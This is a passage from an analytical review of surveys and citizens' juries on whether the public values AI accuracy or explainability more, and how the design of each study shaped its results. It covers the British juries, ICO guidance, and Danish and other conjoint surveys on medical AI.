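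Checking is probably not the only reason people value explanations. Participants in the fifth study knew each system's accuracy and still rated explanation well above "moderately important". But even the best of those systems was wrong one time in ten, and an explanation might help someone find out whether their own case was one of the errors.

### What the slider could not measure

The slider offered a choice that no hospital or employer faces. A system that is "not at all accurate" is useless no matter how explainable it is. Nussberger and colleagues accepted this in their fifth study, where they left out systems that did little better than chance because nobody would want them. Yet half the slider represented systems more explainable than accurate. Anyone who took the labels literally should have moved the marker most of the way towards accuracy.

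Since the average stayed near the middle, many participants probably used the slider to show which property they valued more, without picturing a particular system. Their answers therefore do not show how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The labels exaggerate the difference in explainability too, since developers can usually explain a black box at least partly. So it is hard to say which way more realistic options would have moved the average.

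The definitions may also have favoured accuracy. Participants read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and that a more explainable one lets people understand more about its decisions. Avoiding mistakes sounds more urgent than gaining understanding, and Nussberger and colleagues concede that the wording may have inflated the value people put on accuracy. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, provide some reassurance. They asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were going to deploy it. Participants' choices did not depend on whether they read how often each system was right or how often it was wrong, or on whether they would have to justify a decision. They favoured performance more strongly in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. However, the researchers varied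 how they described performance, and all participants knew that performance was at issue. The experiment did not test a definition that presents explanation as a safeguard against mistakes.

Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer. For the standby seats, the researchers reminded participants that accuracy meant correctly determining who needed to board urgently. Participants who thought seats should go to whoever had waited longest had no way of saying so. The same problem arose with livers. People who want to know a system's criteria may want to dispute its aim as well as its calculation, but the aim was already fixed when participants used the slider.

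The sample in the larger slider study matched the American population by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by education. About 63 percent of participants had at least a four-year degree, and 155 of the 1,344 had a degree in computer science. In the smaller study, the effects of stakes and scarcity held up when the researchers controlled for computer science knowledge. Still, with so many computer science graduates, the larger sample is an imperfect guide to what laypeople think.

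Surveys with other designs have produced conflicting results. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that cost and accuracy influenced people's views of AI in permit applications more than transparency or human involvement did. A Danish conjoint survey on healthcare by Ploug and colleagues (2021) suggests the opposite.

### A British survey that put explanation first

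*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion from the slider studies. In November and December 2022, the two British research institutes surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain from a panel recruited by random sampling. They told respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that it may not always be possible to explain a decision. They then asked which of four statements came closest to the respondent's opinion.

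| Statement | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| "Making the most accurate AI decision is more important than providing an explanation" | 10% |
| "In some circumstances an explanation should be given", even at some cost in accuracy | 26% |
| "An explanation should always be given", even if every AI decision becomes less accurate | 22% |
| "Humans, not computers, should always make the decisions", and should be able to explain them | 31% |

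About a tenth gave no opinion. The institutes conclude that when the two conflict, the British public value explainability over accuracy.

The answers support a narrower conclusion, because the only statement in favour of accuracy is about AI decisions in general. Someone who wants the most accurate cancer scan available, even without an explanation, but would insist on reasons if a computer refused her welfare benefits, would have to choose the second statement. So would someone who puts accuracy first in nearly every case.

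The most popular statement lets respondents avoid the trade-off by rejecting AI decisions altogether, an option Nussberger and colleagues did not offer. Respondents might have chosen it because humans can explain themselves, or because they dislike a computer deciding, as many of the liver survey's respondents did. Excluding the people who chose this statement and those who gave no opinion, about one in six respondents put accuracy first. Accuracy as a blanket rule is therefore unpopular even among people who did not insist on a human decision-maker.

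The question also did not specify how much accuracy would be lost. It concerned AI in general, in a survey that covered uses as different as cancer scans and political advertising, while the slider concerned one decision at a time. This difference probably matters a good deal. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of research with the public, lists several things that affect whether people favour accuracy, including how mechanical the decision is, how serious its consequences are and whether the person affected could do anything useful with an explanation.

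*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021), which reported the results of two citizens' juries, concluded that citizens may value explainability less in healthcare than in other fields. The report on the British survey omits this dependence on context when it cites the juries as having found that people prioritise explainability.

In the British survey, the most common choice among people under 45 was an explanation in some circumstances, while among those aged 45 and over it was for humans to decide.

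The institutes asked 3,513 adults across the United Kingdom the same question, after the same introduction, in October and November 2024. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports that 8 percent put accuracy first and 37 percent wanted humans to decide. In all, 62 percent thought a decision should always come with an explanation, a figure that seems to include those who wanted a human to make it. The equivalent total in the first survey was 53 percent. The report describes the results as consistent with the earlier ones, but if the totals are comparable, support for always giving an explanation grew by nine points in two years. ChatGPT was released two weeks into the first survey's fieldwork, so the second group had seen far more of what AI could do and far more coverage of its failures.

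### Choices between equally accurate systems

Keswani and colleagues removed the trade-off with accuracy. Their participants chose among three kinds of AI for sixteen tasks, knowing that all three were right equally often. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second could, but its reasoning might seem foreign to a human. The third could also explain its output accurately, and it was designed to approach problems as a thoughtful, informed person would.

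A clear majority preferred the human-like system for five of the sixteen tasks, including allocating scarce medical resources, deciding on bail and choosing military targets. Participants tended to prefer the system with unfamiliar reasoning for fixing software, assessing investments and flagging fraudulent payments. The opaque system was most popular for scheduling meetings and forecasting the weather, where many people had no preference. So participants cared little about getting an explanation for routine tasks, even when it did not reduce accuracy, which fits the low ratings that Nussberger and colleagues found for organising pictures.

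The two most popular systems both gave reasons for their decisions, so the preference for the human-like one shows that people wanted reasons of a familiar kind. If people mean this when they call explanation important, a technically faithful account of a program's calculations may not satisfy them. The descriptions probably contributed to this result, since few people would turn down an adviser who thinks like a thoughtful, informed person.

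The choices also don't show that people would accept more errors in return. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a dramatic difference in accuracy could be reason enough to choose the other system. When they asked about an AI that allocates kidneys, most participants called accuracy essential, while just over a quarter said the same of reasoning similar to their own. In a later question about the same system, they defined accuracy as how often its decisions matched those the participant would make with enough time and information, so a person who wants an accurate system already wants one that shares her values.

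How strongly people endorse a principle may tell us little about how they will judge a particular system. Grassini, Taha Mamsheli and colleagues (2026), in *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns*, asked a representative sample of 300 British adults to rate fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and avoiding harm, and then to judge the ethics of six uses of AI. Respondents strongly endorsed all five principles, and rated privacy and avoiding harm highest. They judged medical diagnosis the most ethical use and autonomous weapons the least. But how strongly they endorsed a principle did not predict how they judged the case designed to match it. Their general attitude towards AI was a better predictor.

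The reason may be partly statistical, because when nearly everyone rates a principle highly, the small remaining differences cannot predict much. Grassini and colleagues suggest instead that people weigh several concerns at once when they judge a case. Either way, a legislator who cites high ratings for transparency as a mandate to require it in medical diagnosis is assuming a connection that the researchers looked for in this survey and did not find.

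## Two British citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. Respondents to the surveys described so far had read a few sentences about AI before giving their views. Most jurors chose accuracy over explanation in healthcare, but wanted to keep at least some explanation in hiring and criminal justice.

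### Five days of evidence

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. The ICO was preparing guidance with The Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain AI decisions and wanted to know what the public expected. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation whose founder devised the citizens' jury in 1971, helped run one jury in Coventry and another in Manchester a week later.

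According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, the organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants, most of whom had answered an advertisement on a job website. The jurors, who received £500 each, roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The organisers also wanted jurors to start with typical views, so they asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate and consistent. Of the 36 people chosen, 23 were uncomfortable and ten were comfortable.

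On the first two days, one witness explained the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained data protection law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield for putting explanation first. A three-member oversight panel with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias towards either side.

The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants for a private company, and choosing which offenders a police force should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting. For each use, they had to choose one of three hypothetical systems. The accuracy figures appear in the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019).

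| System | How it works | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Applies rules taken from specialists | 75%, below a human expert | 250 | Full: people can trace its reasoning from start to end |
| Random forest | Combines the answers of many decision trees | 85%, equal to a human expert | 150 | Partial: people know which factors matter, but not how |
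| Deep learning | Finds complex patterns in past cases | 95%, above a human expert | 50 | None |

These options were much clearer than the ends of the slider in the American studies. A juror who chose the expert system over deep learning accepted five times as many errors in return for a full explanation.

### How the jurors voted

The jurors discussed each scenario in small groups, then voted anonymously. They also rated how important it was for the person affected to receive an explanation.

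| Scenario | Expert system | Random forest | Deep learning | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that offered one. So at least ten jurors called an explanation important but gave it up for greater accuracy. This shows that some people hold both views, which the slider studies could only suggest.

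The expert system received the most votes in criminal justice, but 21 of the 36 jurors chose a more accurate system. If the eight who chose deep learning preferred the random forest to the expert system, the random forest would have won a vote between those two by 21 to 15. If the expert system's supporters preferred the random forest to deep learning, it would also have beaten deep learning by 28 to 8. On those assumptions, the jurors in both recruitment and criminal justice collectively preferred a system that gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as a human expert.

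When asked general questions on the last day, none of the 36 jurors said that AI should provide an explanation in every context. Based on the 2022 British survey, about eight people in a group this size would have said so. Most jurors wanted AI to give reasons like a human's where people usually give reasons. Only one wanted AI decisions explained where a human would not normally explain them.

### Why the fields came out differently

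In the health scenarios, jurors talked mainly about saving lives and not wasting organs. Many saw little use for an explanation. They had heard that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis, and some pointed out that a patient cannot change the medical facts behind a decision. The doctor could explain later, once the patient was safe. Urgency cannot be the whole reason, though. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a Manchester research centre's account of the project, reports that jurors thought speed was essential for strokes but not for kidneys. Yet deep learning did slightly better in the kidney vote than in the stroke vote.

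One Coventry group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That fits the patient who gets the kidney, but patients who are passed over may want to know why, as in the dispute over the British liver formula. A few jurors did consider these patients. One worried that the records would favour people who were already healthier, since data on transplant outcomes include only patients well enough to have a transplant.

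Jurors considering recruitment wanted rejected applicants to learn something they could use next time. They also thought that accuracy would mainly benefit the recruitment company, and doubted that there was a single best person for a job. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on during rehabilitation and officers to be able to discuss the decision with them. In both fields, they thought explanations would help people find bias in the system. Some jurors instead chose deep learning for criminal justice because they thought it would remove the prejudices of individual officers.

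Several jurors also doubted that a computer could predict reoffending at all. One thought accuracy mattered less there because the data were "so subjective anyway". A juror who does not believe that the deep-learning system is right 95 percent of the time, or who thinks there is no right answer for it to find, gives up little by rejecting it. Some jurors may have reasoned this way, so the votes on recruitment and criminal justice do not show that people would accept five times as many errors to get an explanation.

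The doubts were reasonable. A later scan can confirm a stroke, but arrest records are a poor measure of offending, and an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done.

Jurors who gave explanation a low priority often also mentioned the money and staff time it would take, mostly in the scenarios involving public services. The organisers had asked them to weigh explanation against accuracy, but some also weighed it against other things the health service could do with the money.

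### What could have swayed the votes

The witnesses differed between the scenarios. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker at the Stroke Association. In the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems in their work. No rejected applicant or arrested person described what it was like to get a decision without reasons. That testimony might have increased support for explanation in recruitment and criminal justice, where it was already strongest, and so widened the contrast with healthcare. The health witnesses, however, may have increased support for accuracy by making jurors think of someone whose life depended on a correct answer.

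The organisers also built the trade-off between accuracy and explanation into the options to present a clear choice, though they knew that some experts considered it artificial. The 20-percentage-point gap in accuracy is far larger than the gaps researchers have measured for many systems that use tables of data, so a company shortlisting applicants from such data might never face the jurors' choice. A large gap is more plausible for a system that diagnoses strokes from brain scans.

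The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also acknowledge that the jury materials may have overemphasised accuracy, and that leaving out how robust the systems were may have led jurors to trust the figures too much. They add that the questions encouraged jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. When the ICO presented the results to people from industry, some asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. The 50 in every 1,000 patients whom the deep-learning system misdiagnoses may have more use for an explanation than the other 950, but choosing the expert system to help them would mean 200 more misdiagnoses per 1,000.

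The two juries agreed closely except on recruitment. In Manchester, each of the three systems got six of the 18 votes, while in Coventry 14 jurors chose the random forest. The totals imply that one of the other four Coventry jurors chose the expert system and three chose deep learning. Both juries had the same witnesses, materials and facilitators, so the difference must have come from the jurors or their discussions. Jurors who have talked to one another for a week do not form their opinions independently, so the result is closer to two observations than to 36. The agreement on healthcare is therefore more informative than the overall majority for the random forest in recruitment.

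McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned the official report's headline finding that jurors clearly preferred accuracy in some settings. McGrath reanalysed the results using the concept of ambivalence, added other measures and considered different forms of explanation, and argued that the findings could have been different. The kidney ratings do suggest ambivalence, since about a third of jurors thought explanation important even though 33 of the 36 voted against it. But people can have mixed feelings and still know which option they would choose, and the majority was very large. McGrath's point about forms of explanation is stronger. The organisers' deep-learning system came with no explanation at all, although a hospital could at least publish how it had tested such a system and who was responsible for it.

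*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* concludes that a universal right to explanation may not match what citizens want, and that policymakers should consider separate rules for each field. It contrasts the jurors with doctors, 88 percent of whom preferred explainable AI in a survey that did not mention any loss of accuracy. The case for separate rules is reasonable, but four scenarios are not enough to show where the rules should differ. Stroke diagnosis and kidney matching, for example, are both decisions about treatment, and the jurors might have voted quite differently on a health insurer's refusal to pay.

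### What the regulator took from the juries

In March 2019, the ICO discussed the results at three meetings with data scientists, executives, lawyers and others who worked with AI. The attendees generally considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Some executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining their systems, when the real obstacles were cost and staff time. If so, many organisations face a choice between explaining their systems and saving money, which the juries did not directly test.

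The guidance came out in May 2020 as ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). It describes six types of explanation:

- the reasons for a decision;
- who is responsible for it;
- what data went into it;
- how the organisation made the system fair;
- how it checked the system's safety and performance;
- what effects the decision may have.

ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors that determine which of these an organisation should emphasise: the field, the effect on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. The regulator drew these factors partly from the juries, and some of its advice closely follows the jurors' reasoning. If a decision depends on behaviour that a person can change, such as how a bank customer spends money, the organisation should give reasons so that the customer can adapt. If it depends on biological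 facts, patients may prefer to hear what the result means for them and how reliable the system is.

The guidance also adopts the jurors' comparison with human decisions. Anyone who would expect an explanation from a person should expect one from whoever is accountable for the AI system. But the guidance does not accept that some decisions need no explanation. It tells organisations that, under data protection law, they are expected to give the people affected an explanation of every AI-assisted decision that uses personal data.

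This seems to reject the health votes, in which 31 and 33 jurors chose a system with no explanation. The regulator answered that people who do not want a system's reasoning may still want other information, such as evidence that it is safe. That is plausible, and it would let a hospital use deep learning and still give some explanation. However, the jurors had not considered different types of explanation, so their votes are not evidence for or against the idea. The regulator also had to apply existing law, which a jury could not change.

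The guidance is not legally binding, and it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to a notice from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the law used to ban significant decisions made wholly by computer, with narrow exceptions, and that the Act replaced this ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. The new rules took effect in February 2026. *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (Burges Salmon, 2026) reports that regulations in force since May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO planned to develop the code in 2026/27.

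The regulator has consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions, which advises organisations not to give "overly-technical or complex explanations", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Some of the 2019 jurors had also worried that people might not understand an explanation, or might receive it when they were in no state to take it in.

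### The Royal Society of Arts' jury and poll

The Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity, began its own citizens' jury a year before those in Coventry and Manchester. Between 25 and 29 people from across England and Wales met for four days from May to October 2018 and heard from 24 expert witnesses. The AI company DeepMind paid for the project. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* reports that jurors discussed when, if ever, using automated decision systems is appropriate. They did not have to choose between explanation and accuracy.

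The RSA's jurors also thought the need for explanation depended on the circumstances. They wanted more when a decision could harm someone, and would accept gaps in the explanation if the results were good enough. In recruitment, they worried about not knowing how an employer had trained its system, though they welcomed the idea of an unbiased assessment for pay rises and promotions. They broadly supported AI in the National Health Service (NHS), where they worried less about transparency than about their data reaching insurers.

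The RSA jurors' conclusions put more weight on formal rights than the later votes might suggest. Their conditions for using automated systems included accountability, which the RSA suggested could mean a legal requirement for explanation and a right to appeal. They also wanted human oversight of significant decisions wherever the subject came up. No one had told them that explanations would make systems less accurate, so they had less reason to limit the requirement for explanation. The RSA wrote the report from summaries the jurors had approved, and there are no vote counts to show how many people held each view.

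The RSA attributes the support for AI in healthcare partly to trust in the NHS, and the concern about police use of facial recognition partly to low trust in the police. Trust may also have affected the 2019 votes, since both health scenarios involved the NHS, while the others involved a private company and a police force. Jurors who accepted an unexplained decision about a kidney may have trusted the NHS as much as the system's accuracy. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask about medical decisions made by an organisation that people distrust.

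The RSA also commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,074 adults in April 2018. Only 32 percent knew that organisations used AI to make decisions, and 9 percent knew about its use in criminal justice. The RSA reports that 60 percent opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The 2019 organisers used the poll's question about full automation to select their jurors. In the poll, 64 percent of the public were uncomfortable with automating more decisions even as accuracy and consistency improved, and 26 percent were comfortable.

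People who object to automation altogether had no way to say so in the 2019 votes, because all three options were AI systems. Some of them may have chosen the expert system as the closest option to a human decision. One Manchester group favoured it for criminal justice because they expected it to involve more contact with officers, who could take an offender's feelings and remorse into account, but the definition of an expert system does not include such contact.

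## Patient and population surveys that put responsibility and explanation first

The 2019 jurors could choose how accurate and explainable a system should be, but not who would be responsible for its decisions. When healthcare surveys have included responsibility, many respondents have cared about it most. Respondents in several of these surveys also put explanation well above performance, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that laypeople mainly want accuracy.

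### The Danish conjoint survey

For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues surveyed 1,027 adults from a sample designed to represent the Danish population. Respondents imagined that a hospital would use an AI system to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. In each of twelve rounds, they saw three systems and either chose one or rejected all three. The systems differed in six attributes, which the researchers selected with the help of two focus groups.

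The researchers used these choices to estimate a "part-worth utility" for each version of each attribute, a number showing how much that version adds to or subtracts from a system's appeal. The utilities within an attribute add up to zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. An attribute's weight is usually the range between its highest and lowest utilities divided by the sum of the ranges for all attributes.

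| Attribute | Highest utility | Lowest utility | Range | Share of all ranges | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.900 (physician) | -1.900 (system) | 3.800 | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Explanation | 1.106 (as good as a physician's) | -0.836 (none) | 1.942 | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | 0.602 (tested for it) | -0.602 (not tested) | 1.204 | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Performance | 0.267 (significantly better than a physician) | -0.319 (equally good) | 0.586 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
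| Type of decision | 0.123 (diagnosis) | -0.123 (treatment) | 0.246 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Severity of illness | 0.060 (less severe only) | -0.060 (any) | 0.120 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The shares are close to the published weights but don't match them. The published weights match a calculation that uses only the highest utility of each attribute. For responsibility, that is 1.900 out of a total of 4.058, or 46.8 percent. This shortcut makes no difference for attributes with two versions, because their utilities are equal and opposite. With three versions, it overstates the weight of explanation and slightly understates that of performance, but the ranking stays the same.

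By these utilities, a system that performs significantly better than a physician but offers no explanation scores -0.569 (0.267 minus 0.836). A system that matches a physician in both performance and explainability scores 0.787. If everything else is equal, the average respondent therefore prefers the second system, despite its significantly lower performance.

Most of the value of an explanation came from its being as good as a physician's. An explanation that fell short of a physician's added 0.566 over no explanation, and one that matched it added a further 1.376. A developer who attaches a post-hoc explanation to a black box may therefore gain little favour with patients if they find it less satisfactory than a doctor's.

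What respondents meant by responsibility is less clear. They may have wanted human oversight, with a physician making the final decision, or someone to hold to account if the decision turned out badly. A physician who signed off every output without reading it might provide accountability but not oversight. The only alternative in the survey was that the system itself was responsible, and a patient cannot sue a program or have it struck off. If the survey had included a hospital or manufacturer that accepted liability, the preference for the physician might have been weaker.

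### How the options on offer affect the weight of performance

The Danish survey included no system that performed worse than a physician. Ploug and colleagues left such systems out because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have changed the weight respondents gave to performance. The 6.6 percent therefore measures how much people value improvement on a physician's performance, and is only weak evidence of how much they would mind a system that performed worse.

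If the survey had included a system clearly worse than a physician, and respondents had placed it a hypothetical 1.5 units below one as good as a physician, the range for performance would have grown from 0.586 to 2.086. Its share would have risen from 7 percent to 22 percent, moving it just ahead of explanation at 21 percent, even though what respondents valued had not changed.

Two later surveys did include worse systems, and performance mattered most in both. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash, where an AI would analyse a photograph of it. Respondents saw visits in pairs and chose one from each pair. They were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than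 a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician raised the likelihood by 18.4 points, training data that represented the whole population by 11.9, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, by 11.1.

However, 19.1 of the 32.5 points for performance came from the first step, between a system that performs worse than a general practitioner and one that performs about the same. If the researchers had left out the worst system, as the Danish researchers did, the range would have been 13.4 points and the clinician would have ranked first.

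In German data, too, the ranking of reliability and transparency depends on which systems the survey describes. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), 3,030 people living in Germany read short descriptions of a hospital's AI system and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. For diagnosis, support was 1.48 points higher for a system that made wrong decisions less often than doctors than for one that did so more often. The gap between a system that doctors could trace and constantly monitor and one they could neither trace nor monitor was 0.86 points. But if the survey had left out the system that erred more often than doctors, the gap for reliability would have been 0.70, and transparency would have come first. Kühne and colleagues combined tracing and monitoring in one attribute, so their results can't separate the wish for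 explanation from the wish for oversight.

The missing option probably doesn't account for the whole Danish result. In the American survey, moving up from "worse than a general practitioner" mattered about 1.4 times as much to respondents as all further improvement. If Danish respondents had reacted in the same proportion, performance would have had about 16 percent of the weight and explanation 22 percent. In Germany the ratio was about 1.1. These comparisons are rough because the surveys measured preferences on different scales and described performance differently. But for performance to overtake explanation, Danes would probably have needed to dislike a substandard system considerably more than Americans or Germans did.

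Bracic and colleagues did not include explanation among the attributes in their American survey, so it cannot show whether explanation or performance matters more. It does show that people care a great deal about performance when there is a real chance they will get something worse than a doctor.

### Singapore and skin cancer

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the Danish questionnaire for Singapore. Among 596 respondents, responsibility had 31.5 percent of the weight, explainability 27.7 percent and testing for discrimination 15.9 percent. The quality of the system's suggestions had about 9 percent, slightly less than the severity of the illnesses it dealt with. Responsibility's lead over explainability was much smaller than in Denmark, and the most attractive single feature was a suggestion that could be explained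 as well as a doctor's.

This is useful evidence that the Danish ranking was not specific to Denmark. It is not an independent check on the method, because two of the Danish researchers took part and every system was again at least as good as a doctor. Toh and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Nussberger and colleagues, whose participants leaned towards accuracy on a slider. But one end of that slider was a system with no accuracy at all, which weakens the contrast.

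In a conjoint survey on skin cancer diagnosis, patients gave explainability 26.6 percent of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 percent (Hekler and Buettner, 2026, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*). This result is harder to dismiss than the previous one because the options this time included an AI that performed worse than the average dermatologist. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, who gave explainability 29.5 percent and accuracy 16.0 percent. Of all patients, 41.6 percent would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its assessment.

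The range for explainability was wide too. The lowest level was a system that gave no reasons for individual assessments and had not been shown, even in a trial, to focus on biologically relevant parts of the skin. Patients might reject that system because they doubted it worked, whatever its stated accuracy. But the researchers treated traceability as a separate attribute, so the 26.6 percent may leave out some of the value patients placed on understanding a decision. Only 178 patients took part, and many had had melanoma.

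The 115 dermatologists in the same survey reversed the order, giving accuracy 33 percent of the weight and explainability 20 percent. Ploug and colleagues cite a similar result from engineering, where industry experts choosing a system to help maintain aircraft turbines gave performance a weight of 0.61 and explainability 0.20. In these two studies the professionals put accuracy first, the opposite of the usual account of what experts and laypeople want. Dermatologists may have less need for an explanation because they can compare a program's output with their own reading of the skin, which most patients cannot do.

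### What 13,806 hospital patients chose

The largest survey took place in 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected answers from 13,806 patients, about half of them in radiology departments. One question asked patients to suppose that an AI makes a diagnosis, and to say which of two kinds they would prefer:

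- "A high degree of accuracy, the decision path is clearly comprehensible (explainable AI)", which 70.2 percent chose;
- "A higher accuracy, the decision path however, is not comprehensible", which 29.8 percent chose.

Most patients on every continent preferred the explainable system, from 62.8 percent in Asia to 80.8 percent in South America. Busch and colleagues describe this as a preference for explainable AI even if it is slightly less accurate, but the survey question did not specify how much accuracy would be lost. It also described the explainable system as highly accurate, so patients may have pictured giving up very little.

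Another question asked how patients would like to receive a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors.

| Arrangement | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Physicians diagnose alone | 6.6% |
| Both diagnose, and physicians make the final decision | 72.9% |
| Both diagnose, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both diagnose, and the AI makes the final decision | 2.5% |
| The AI diagnoses alone | 4.4% |

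Few patients wanted to exclude AI, but nearly three-quarters wanted a physician to make the final decision. The question stipulated equal accuracy, so this result does not show that patients would want a physician to override a more accurate program. When asked whether they would trust a "highly accurate" AI to make a vital decision for them, 42.9 percent agreed and 29.9 percent disagreed, so a substantial minority seem willing to give up physician control if the system is accurate enough.

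Of the 199 patients who described their health as very poor and answered the question, 56 percent had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7 percent of those in very good health. Surveys of the general public mostly reach people who are not seriously ill, so they may understate the doubts of the people medical AI affects most. But the preference for explainable AI hardly varied between groups. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms rather than drawing random samples, so people with strong views may have been more likely to fill them in.

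Hekler and Buettner cite a study by Benda and colleagues in which 57.8 percent of participants were uncomfortable with an AI that was more than 98 percent accurate but could not be explained, and 76.6 percent were uncomfortable with one that was 90 percent accurate. Higher accuracy evidently reassured some people. A patient who is uncomfortable with a system might still choose it over a less accurate alternative.

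### Surveys in which nearly everything mattered

An Australian survey seems to support both sides. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (2022) reports how people surveyed in March 2020 rated seven qualities of an AI system in four situations: diagnosing illness from a medical test, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, processing a claim for unemployment benefits, and advising carers about payments. Accuracy ranked first and reducing costs ranked last in all four. On a scale from 1 ("extremely important") to 5 ("not at all important"), accuracy averaged between 1.49 and 1.61, human contact between 1.78 and 1.88, and explanation between 1.86 and 2.02.

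On a five-point scale, 52 percent of Australian respondents leaned towards human contact and discretion, 20.3 percent leaned towards the speed, accuracy and convenience AI might bring, and 27.7 percent chose the middle. About two and a half times as many therefore preferred the human qualities as preferred the others. The article's summary states that four in five Australians valued human contact and discretion more, but the share reaches four in five only if it includes those who chose the middle.

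Even that result is weak evidence of how much people value accuracy alone, because the question combined accuracy with speed, which was rated among the least important qualities. Someone who would wait a month for a more accurate diagnosis but also wanted to talk to a nurse had no obvious way to answer.

The Australians also judged particular uses of AI that had both benefits and drawbacks. Although they rated accuracy highest, more of them opposed (41.6 percent) than supported (29.1 percent) hospital systems that recommended diagnoses and treatments but could not explain them to physicians. Support was lower, at 27 percent, for systems that would cause physicians to lose their skills, and 48.3 percent opposed them. Respondents were similarly opposed to unexplained recommendations in employment services, so there was little sign that people are more willing to do without explanations in healthcare,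 as the 2019 jurors were.

In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) surveyed 643 Danish adults about eight decisions, ranging from medical diagnosis and ambulance dispatch to consumer loans and parking tickets. For each decision, respondents rated how far they agreed that five protections were important to them, from 1 ("completely agree") to 5 ("completely disagree"). The average rating was 1.90 or lower for every protection in every decision, which is on the "agree" side of the scale.

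| Protection | Medical diagnosis | Ambulance dispatch | Parking ticket | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the AI does not discriminate | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| A human is responsible | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| A human can explain the decision | 1.49 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| The system performs at least as well as a human | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Knowing that AI is involved | 1.61 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.81 |

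The differences are small, but the order changes from one use to another in ways that make sense. Human responsibility ranked first for medical diagnosis and last for parking tickets, where a mistake costs little and the driver can pay the fine. Explanation ranked below performance for ambulances, perhaps because a caller's first concern is that the ambulance arrives. Knowing that the system does not discriminate had the best overall average of the protections. Surveys limited to accuracy and explanation leave it out.

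The questions asked for ratings, and Holm and Ploug acknowledge that this design cannot show what people would give up to get one of the protections. The ratings are better evidence that laypeople want several things from an AI system than of how they rank those things.

### How these results fit with the preference for accuracy

Hekler and Buettner note that patients in the dermatology survey put explainability first, whereas most of the 2019 jurors chose accuracy in healthcare when they had to choose explicitly between the two. The forced choice cannot fully explain this difference, because conjoint surveys force choices too. The options also differed, and the Danish utilities show how much that could matter.

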